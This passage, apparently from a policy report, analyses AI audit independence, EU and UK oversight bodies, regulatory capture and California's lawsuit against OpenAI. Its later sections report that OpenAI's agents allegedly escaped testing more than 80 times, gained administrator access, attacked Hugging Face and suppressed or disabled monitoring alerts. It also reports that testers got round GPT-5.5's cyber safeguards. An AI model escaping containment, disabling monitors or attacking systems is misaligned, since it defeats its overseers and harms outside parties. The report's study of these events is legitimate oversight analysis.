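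Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm that helps design a developer's controls, tests them within a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on assessors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter accreditation rules could bring it customers. Her description of the gap is still accurate, and anyone can check it against the accord's text.

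The promise to inform a board committee has some value. Boeing's managers had information about MCAS that never reached the people who could have acted on it, and a direct report from an outsider makes such a failure less likely. But if the committee ignored a report, the public would not learn of it. The signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

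### The accounting model

American financial auditing went through a similar change after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25m from auditing Enron and $27m from other work for it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling bookkeeping, systems design and several other services to the companies they audit. It also requires the partners who lead and review an audit to hand over to others after five years.

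The act left companies paying for their own audits, an arrangement that biases judgement according to moral seduction theory. However, it moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine firms or bar them from the work. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy, so its funding does not depend on the firms it inspects.

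The evidence is strongest for inspection. Some foreign governments stopped the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors, which let Phillip Lamoreaux compare inspected and uninspected auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), he found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, so the difference probably did not come from their home countries alone. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once inspections began, which suggests they trusted the figures more.

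Changing the partner seems to help less. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found that after a new partner took over, there was no change in how often accounts contained misstatements, but companies discovered and announced more past errors. A new partner may notice what the last one missed but be just as easy to mislead. Rotation did not produce honest audits in Gujarat either.

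Inspection has not made audits reliably good. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed. That figure overstates the problem across the profession, because the inspectors choose many of the riskier audits. The inspectors can also be compromised. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB who obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and it paid a $50m penalty in 2019.

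Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Neither Illinois nor California has created one. California's agency can remove an auditor after a complaint, but neither state routinely inspects auditors' work. Judging by the evidence from accounting, routine inspections are probably the most important thing missing in both states.

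### Regulatory markets

A more radical model would let private bodies write the detailed rules as well as check compliance. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

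Private regulators could hire experts at market salaries and change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law, while public officials would still decide how much risk to accept. SB 813 adopts only part of this idea. California will designate private organisations that use their own methods, but it has not set a level of risk for them to enforce and does not require developers to submit to any of them. Clark's company would be a customer in such a market, and might prefer private regulators to a public one because it could choose among them.

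The main objection is that private regulators could compete for clients by being lenient, as bond raters may have done. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. That threat should work for harms that happen often. If a private regulator of self-driving cars let its clients cut corners on safety, the government would soon see more accidents.

It works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose that a private regulator's licence is worth $200m in future profits, and that leniency would win it a client worth $5m a year but raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the government withdraws licences only after disasters, leniency costs the private regulator an expected $0.2m a year (0.1% of $200m), which is far less than the $5m it gains. The private regulator therefore has the judgment-proof problem too.

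Inspection would change the calculation. The expected loss would match the $5m gain if the private regulator faced a 2.5 per cent chance of losing its licence each year. If the government examined a random tenth of client files each year and detected leniency half the time, the chance would be 5 per cent and the expected loss $10m. The government would have to judge the private regulators' work directly instead of waiting for results, and that would take some of the expertise the market was meant to supply. It would still need fewer experts than if it regulated every developer itself.

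The government would also have to be willing to withdraw a licence. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large firms to audit most of the biggest American companies, and losing another would leave some clients with very little choice. If only three or four private regulators could assess a frontier model, the government might hesitate to close one, and the regulators would know that. Large fines or a ban on taking new clients would be easier to impose.

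### Paying evaluators from a common pool

In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, likewise fears that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond rating. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

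From 2027, each large developer in Illinois must pay a share of the state's cost of administering its AI law. If legislators changed the law, the state could add the cost of audits to that charge and pay the auditors itself.

Cost should not be an obstacle. Even if a thorough audit cost $20m, fifty times the value of the credits used in the Hugging Face inquiry, it would be less than 0.1 per cent of the $33bn that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Smaller developers would find an equal share of the cost harder to afford, so a levy based on revenue would be fairer and would prevent the largest companies from using audit costs to keep out competitors.

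A pool would achieve little if developers could still choose which evaluators it paid. An evaluator would be just as eager to please a developer that selected it to receive $20m from the pool as one that paid it $20m directly. The Gujarat trial combined central payment with random assignment and repeat checks, so it could not show that central payment would have worked without them. A pool for AI evaluators would need someone other than the developer to assign the work, and probably someone to repeat part of it.

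A pool also does not solve the problem of access. METR already takes no fees, but it would have less to fear from writing a harsh report if the law required developers to admit whichever evaluator the pool assigned. If contributions to the pool were voluntary, a developer unhappy with a report could stop paying. Government funding would reduce that risk but make evaluators more dependent on politicians, who may want a local company to succeed.

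Anthropic deserves some credit for supporting a pool, which would give it less control over the people who judge it. For now it pays Accenture directly, which is understandable because no pool exists. Supporting a pool that chose Anthropic's auditors without consulting the company would show stronger commitment.

### Will companies do only the minimum?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations that commission assessments only to satisfy the law tend to do as little as they can. That could make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes, he told Jefferson Public Radio. Bauer-Kahan is more worried about voluntary tests that companies run for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them.

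Gujarat's experience supports both of them. The original compulsory audits were poor, but reports became much more truthful after the terms changed, even though the legal duty stayed the same, so compulsion had not made the audits bad. Illinois has copied several features of the weaker system: the client chooses and pays the auditor, and no one routinely checks the auditor's work. Illinois does at least require publication, so other experts can criticize careless reports.

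A more serious risk is that the legal audit will replace better voluntary arrangements. No Illinois auditor will be entitled to as much access as METR has at Anthropic, or as much freedom to publish. A developer with a legal certificate might decide that it no longer needs to offer outsiders such favourable terms. The law cannot easily prevent this, but it requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, so any cutback would be public.

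Timing is another weakness of the Illinois law. Developers do not have to wait for the auditor's opinion before releasing a model, so an annual audit could take place eleven months after a dangerous one is released. The law can encourage better habits for later releases, but someone else would have to stop a dangerous model from being released in the meantime.

### Are there enough auditors?

A good audit of a frontier developer needs people who understand model behaviour, security and how companies make decisions. In their guidelines, O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues add privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety, and call for auditors to examine the incentives inside the company. Few organisations have all these skills. Illinois lets an auditor contract with experts instead of employing them, so an accounting firm could hire a small safety group to run the technical tests. Brundage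 and colleagues also suggest consortia, and an accreditation programme with different levels and specialties.

Accountants have begun to prepare for this market. According to Desai, their American institute has joined with AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company, to offer a service that examines a company's controls and tests its AI agents every quarter. Two people from AIUC helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for the number of audit providers to grow rapidly. Large accounting and consulting firms can supply staff much faster than safety nonprofits can, but they also sell other services to technology companies. A strict version of the Sarbanes-Oxley limits would therefore exclude some of the firms that could do most to relieve the shortage.

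Strict rules can reduce the supply of auditors in other ways too. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011) that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 act. These firms had generally done worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits afterwards. Accounting had enough other firms to take over those clients. In AI, a rule that disqualified two or three evaluators could leave some developers without a competent one.

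The shortage of auditors is a reason to phase in the strictest rules and start with those that need the fewest experts. Disclosing commercial ties requires almost no expert time. Requiring auditors to share their results, as Siegel-Singh recommends, would let other evaluators judge the quality of their work. The shortage is a poor reason to let developers choose their auditors, because assigning existing auditors to developers would not require more auditors. The Illinois audit requirement will initially apply to only a few companies, so the shortage is more manageable than if every business that used AI needed an audit.

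### Rules still to come

Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him in November 2026 on requiring evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and on setting standards for an adequate audit, which neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 does in detail. Requiring embedded evaluators would make Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR closer to a legal duty, and would make it much harder for a developer to end such an arrangement after a critical report. In a Carnegie Endowment survey, roughly three-quarters of Californians said the government should require tests of advanced models, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

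The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would make testing a federal requirement. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported it, and in September 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote. The committee had not voted by early October.

A federal law could replace the Illinois audit even without overriding state law. The Illinois General Assembly agreed to let developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead, but only if its requirements for independent audits and incident reports are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A federal rule that let developers run all their own tests would not qualify.

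## The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

The European Union can both criticise a model and keep it off the market, whereas an auditor in Illinois will only be able to criticise it. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, but only when their developers agree. Taxpayers fund both bodies, so neither depends on a developer's fees.

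### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They must also report serious incidents.

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the Office can require a developer to supply any information needed to check that it complies with the Act. If that information is not enough, *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the developer's model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a large-scale risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before any evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

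*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. The European Commission can demand source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and everything else the developer's employees can reach. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators looked at. METR's access at Anthropic may be nearly as deep, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily.

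The Commission also chooses the evaluators. It can appoint outside experts through an open call, from the scientific panel or by public procurement. A developer may object to an expert but has no veto. This is as close as AI regulation has come to the Gujarat reform, in which factories had to accept the auditor they were assigned. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, but it could still appoint one who has. Excluding all such experts could rule out most organisations that know how to test a frontier model, including the four that OpenAI signed up in November.

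*Article 93* lets the Commission tell a developer to reduce a model's risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This power could stop a dangerous release in Europe, which an annual audit cannot do.

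Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15m if that is higher. The same limit applies to a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers. In the worked example, the firm gained $1.1bn by releasing at once. If the release broke the Act, the maximum fine would exceed that gain for any firm with turnover above about $37bn. Based on its revenue so far, Anthropic will probably pass that mark in 2026. But if a firm put the chance of the maximum fine at only 50 per cent, its turnover would have to be above $73bn for the expected fine to exceed the gain. Losing European sales could cost the firm more than the fine.

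The developer has no editorial control over any of this. The public may still learn little, because Article 92 does not oblige the Commission to publish an evaluation and the Commission must protect business secrets in its proceedings.

### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a developer that keeps to the Code also complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta has not, as Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

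Signatories must test their own models and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test them, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that these evaluators should get adequate access, which can include a model's written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety restrictions.

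Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an evaluator is independent if it does not depend financially, operationally or managerially on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The developer still chooses the evaluator and may pay it. An evaluator with many clients might therefore qualify where one with a single large client would not.

Under one of two exemptions, a developer needs no outside evaluator if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions for comparison. The developer makes this comparison itself, so a self-interested assessment can determine whether an outsider examines the model.

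The other exemption applies when a developer cannot secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The developer may then go ahead without one but should allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators are scarce enough that some developers may need this exemption, but others could abuse it. A developer that offered two weeks' access on restrictive terms could truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted. Before the Code was final, the *Position Statement* from the think tank interface proposed requiring developers to search for four weeks first. The Office could go further and look for an evaluator itself before accepting that none was available.

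### The Office's first four months

Before August, the Commission had to wait for companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model in May, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to any discussion of access, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the two companies did tell the Commission about that summer's hacking incidents before they told the public.

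The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

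In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself instead of relying on what developers tell it.

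According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that competition could lead companies to sell products they had not tested enough. She suspected that some warnings about AI were marketing, but said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not release it.

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A legal duty to report helps only with incidents that the developer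 has noticed.

The Office was still gathering information in late November. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans. In a letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Until the Office can check these claims, its legal right to see everything will be less useful than it appears.

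### A British institute that needs an invitation

The UK government founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the institute still has no right to enter their premises or test their systems.

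The institute gets access through voluntary agreements, and most of the terms are private. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the institute pre-release access. By the end of that year, the institute had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release under the voluntary system, but the companies decided when to give it access.

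The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66m a year and employs more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for the industry. The combined company shares of two average Anthropic employees are worth roughly the institute's annual budget.

The institute decides what to publish, within the limits of its agreements. It says in its published approach to evaluations that it may release selected results but will protect confidential and commercially sensitive material. When it reported on five models in May 2024, it labelled them by colour instead of name, so the public learned something about the industry without being able to judge any particular company. The institute is also part of a government department and answers to ministers, who could discourage a report that embarrassed a company they wanted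 to attract.

The institute has nevertheless published findings that developers would not have welcomed. In April 2026 it reported that its testers had found a way around the safeguards meant to prevent the misuse of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. The method worked on every harmful request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm that the final version worked, because OpenAI had misconfigured the version it supplied. A body with the Commission's powers could have insisted on a correctly configured one.

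Like the British institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. In June 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and also told it to guard against what the commerce secretary considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so it has to both judge American developers and defend them abroad.

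### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of why public bodies come to serve the companies they supervise. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can offer an industry subsidies, protection from new competitors, limits on substitute products and fixed prices, and the industry can offer politicians votes and money in return.

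The public loses this contest because its losses are spread across so many people. Suppose a lenient rule is worth $1bn a year to each of five AI developers and costs each of the EU's 450 million residents $20 a year. The public loses $9bn and the developers gain only $5bn, but each developer has a reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any resident has a reason to read the rule.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States with more farm lorries tended to allow heavier loads, as did states where railways carried goods over longer distances and so competed less with lorries. A contest between interests explains this pattern better than a neutral judgement about road damage does. Stigler's theory also allows for strict regulation, since established developers might welcome expensive safety rules that a new rival could not afford.

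Sam Peltzman (1976) modified the theory by pointing out that politicians also need consumers' votes, so an industry will rarely get everything it wants. Critics gained a further argument in 1978, when Congress removed most economic regulation of American airlines even though most of the large airlines opposed this. If the industry had controlled its regulator, it should have been able to preserve the regulation.

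In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss objected that people diagnose capture too easily. A rule that benefits an industry may also benefit the public. To prove capture, a critic has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry caused the move. They also thought that capture is usually partial and that good institutional design can limit it.

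In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. This looks like capture under Stigler's theory. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, and the powers over general-purpose models came into force on time, so capture would remain unproven under Carpenter and Moss's test.

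### What governments want from AI companies

A government can have reasons to favour a developer even without being lobbied. AI companies bring investment and pay taxes. In September 2025 American technology companies promised to invest £31bn in the UK. Two months earlier, the British technology secretary, whose department runs the institute, had signed an agreement with OpenAI on data centre investment, the use of AI in public services and sharing safety information with the institute. The agreement was not binding, but in it the same minister sought a company's investment and products as well as the evidence needed to judge it.

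The EU has the same mixture of aims. Uuk reports that at its November 2026 meeting, the AI Board discussed how to increase the use of AI in European industry. The Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model but does not need its consent, which limits the damage if some member states put industry first.

Governments are also customers of AI developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200m each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Being a customer gives a government a reason to want reliable models and some bargaining power over their makers. But a military that depends on a model may not want another department to find fault with it.

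National rivalry can bias a judge in either direction. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's binding rules for the largest models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was by then a Mistral adviser and shareholder. Most frontier developers are now American, so the EU has less reason to be lenient with them and may even gain from being strict. The open letter to EU leaders argued that full enforcement would benefit European companies.

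Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Office's first requests went to companies in the US, Europe and Asia. This is mild evidence that the Office is even-handed. A better test will be whether it penalises a European developer for something it has already penalised an American one for.

The American testing centre faces the opposite temptation. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well be right, but the commerce secretary used them to argue against relying on foreign AI. An equally harsh report on an American company would be better evidence that the centre is impartial.

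People move between governments and developers too. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. He said he would give the pay to charity, and the rules barred him from lobbying the government for a period. George Osborne, a former finance minister, runs OpenAI's programme for working with governments and wrote to the Commission with OpenAI's offer of access, iTnews reports. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute could hardly test frontier models without people who have worked at developers. Officials who hope to join a developer later have a more worrying conflict of interest, like auditors who hope to work for a client.

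International bodies face similar doubts. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and in September 2026 Byline Times reported on funding ties among its members. The panel's rules require members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. A funding tie does not show that a member has biased a finding, and AI research costs so much that a panel with no such ties would probably lack expertise. But to judge how serious the ties are, outsiders would need to see each member's declaration, which the UN could publish beside the panel's reports. The panel can only advise, so any bias would do less direct harm than bias in a regulator, though governments may rely on its conclusions when they write rules.

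### Skill, pay and speed

Public judges have a major advantage over METR or Apollo because a developer cannot punish them by withdrawing access, though this is only partly true of the UK AI Security Institute. If OpenAI stops cooperating, the institute will still exist, but it will have no unreleased OpenAI models to test.

Voters can also remove a government that protects them badly. In the US elections of November 2026, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But elections are a limited check, because voters choose a government for many reasons, they don't elect the Commission's officials, and few of them can judge a developer's estimate of risk.

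Governments are weakest on expertise. Christoph considers the AI Office badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A regulator that cannot hire enough experts may rely on the developer's own staff, as the FAA did at Boeing. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, capacity and agility to keep up.

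The two approaches can work together, since the Commission may appoint private experts while keeping its own power to compel. A levy on developers could easily cover the €32m a year needed to pay 160 people €200,000 each.

Enforcement can take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's taking effect, but did not fine it until December 2025, two years later. AI developers can release and replace several generations of models in that time. The Commission could act sooner by using its power to order urgent measures, but it would first need evidence suggesting that a developer had broken the law, and it has only begun to build the facilities to gather that evidence itself.

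## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its nonprofit parent in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face and a series of similar incidents. Other states had already sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users, but this was the first state suit over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The EU's AI Office has been asking OpenAI for information since August, and the California court may soon order the company to hand over internal documents and make its managers testify under oath. No court had ruled on the allegations by late November.

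### The two claims

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on two laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, such as a ban on entering computer systems without permission. Courts have several tests of unfairness, and a common one weighs the harm a practice does against the reasons for it. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money as a result.

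The other claim is public nuisance, an interference with health, comfort or the use of property that affects a considerable number of people. California must show that OpenAI caused a substantial interference and that its conduct was unreasonable, which roughly means the harm outweighed the conduct's social value. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

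The deception claim mainly protects people who relied on OpenAI's assurances, such as its customers, while the nuisance claim also covers strangers whose systems an AI agent might attack.

### What OpenAI promised

California says that OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading. The table compares OpenAI's assurances, as the state describes them, with the state's allegations.

| OpenAI's assurance | California's allegation |
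|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
| It monitored its models robustly | It did not carry out the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for |
| Its test environments were strong enough to contain the models | It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and some gained administrator-level access to its own critical systems |
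| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting |

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, describes the later part of the complaint that contains the allegation about the Preparedness Framework. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, which gives the allegation some support.

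The figure of 80 also came from OpenAI, which gave it to the attorney general's office. It is higher than the number OpenAI has disclosed publicly. International Business Times UK points out that these are incidents in which OpenAI says it lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and California complains that OpenAI has not supplied enough detail to tell.

The allegation about removing safeguards is weaker on its own, because developers have a good reason to remove them in some tests. Testers cannot find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to attempt one. Removing the safeguards would support the deception claim only if OpenAI had led people to believe the safeguards were still in place.

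The exact wording of each promise will matter because OpenAI may try the puffery defence that S&P used. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said "Safety is our highest priority" (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). A judge could well treat that as too vague to deceive anyone. A statement that staff constantly oversee a test is much more specific, and test records could show whether it was true.

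OpenAI could also argue that few people choose ChatGPT because of how the company tests unreleased models. This may be true of someone who uses it to write letters, but it is less convincing for a business that lets OpenAI's agents into its computer systems.

### The alleged culture of growth before safety

California calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite signs that its safeguards could not contain the models. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The complaint quotes current and former employees who saw "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress would soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint also says that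 a pause in training OpenAI's most capable models, announced on 25 September, ended on 1 October.

Most of this evidence is also consistent with an honest mistake. Managers who sincerely thought the risk was small would have continued testing too, and six days might have been long enough to fix a simple fault. The employees' warning shows that people who knew the company were worried, but not why its managers made particular decisions. Discouraging staff from raising concerns would be harder to explain as an honest mistake, if California can prove it.

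The best evidence would be internal messages in which managers acknowledged a danger and went ahead for commercial reasons. Such messages did S&P the most damage. Bonta can win without proving anything about OpenAI's culture, because a false assurance can mislead the public whatever its motive. Proof of a deliberate choice could still increase the penalty, since California judges consider wilfulness when setting it.

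### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major developers have found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company had also notified the affected organisations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

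He is right that other developers have the same problem. Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they should not have. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that evaluators including METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

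Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Four nonprofits have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They argue that none of the five can reliably control its models and ask the court to intervene. As private plaintiffs, they must show that they lost money or property, which the law does not require of Bonta.

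OpenAI's rivals have the same problem, which helps OpenAI more against the nuisance claim than against the deception claim. If nobody knows how to contain these agents reliably, a judge may hesitate to call OpenAI's precautions unreasonable, though the judge could also conclude that nobody should be running such tests yet. But a false statement about OpenAI's monitoring would be just as misleading even if Anthropic's monitoring were equally poor.

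The published reports are a partial answer to the lawsuit. OpenAI barred METR's investigators from examining how well its safeguards and response had worked, so it cannot use their report to rebut the accusation that both were inadequate. The new safeguards matter more to what happens next, because a judge may see less need for an order if OpenAI has already fixed the problem. But California also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

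The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and says that OpenAI has since supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has cooperated constructively. Less than seven weeks passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit, which is a short time to gather records of more than 80 incidents but probably long enough to list them.

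### Does public nuisance law fit?

Public nuisance law developed to deal with problems such as blocked roads and foul air, but American states have used it against the makers of many modern products. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. They had to pay to remove the hazard, even though they had sold the paint decades earlier and no longer controlled it. San Francisco's trial judges must follow this ruling where it applies.

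Oklahoma's supreme court reached the opposite result in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021) and threw out a $465m award over the marketing of opioid painkillers. The court reasoned that the company did not control its drugs after selling them, and that judges should not use nuisance law to solve policy problems that are the legislature's responsibility. The ruling does not bind a California judge, but OpenAI's lawyers could use its arguments.

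The argument about control would not help OpenAI much. OpenAI was running the tests itself when its agents attacked, so it is more like a factory whose fumes drift over a town than a company whose customers misuse its product. Florida's June 2026 suit, which also pleads public nuisance, concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The opioid ruling is a greater threat to that kind of claim.

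The more serious argument is that legislators should decide how developers contain frontier models, because the question is technical and affects a whole industry, and legislators can hear from everyone concerned before they write a rule. California must also show that the interference affected a considerable number of people, but an attack on Hugging Face might look like a wrong to one company. The state answers that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time. Courts have accepted arguments about risk before, for instance by treating gunpowder stored near houses as a nuisance before it exploded. People understood gunpowder well, however, and a judge would find it much harder to estimate the danger from OpenAI's next test.

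### What the court can find out

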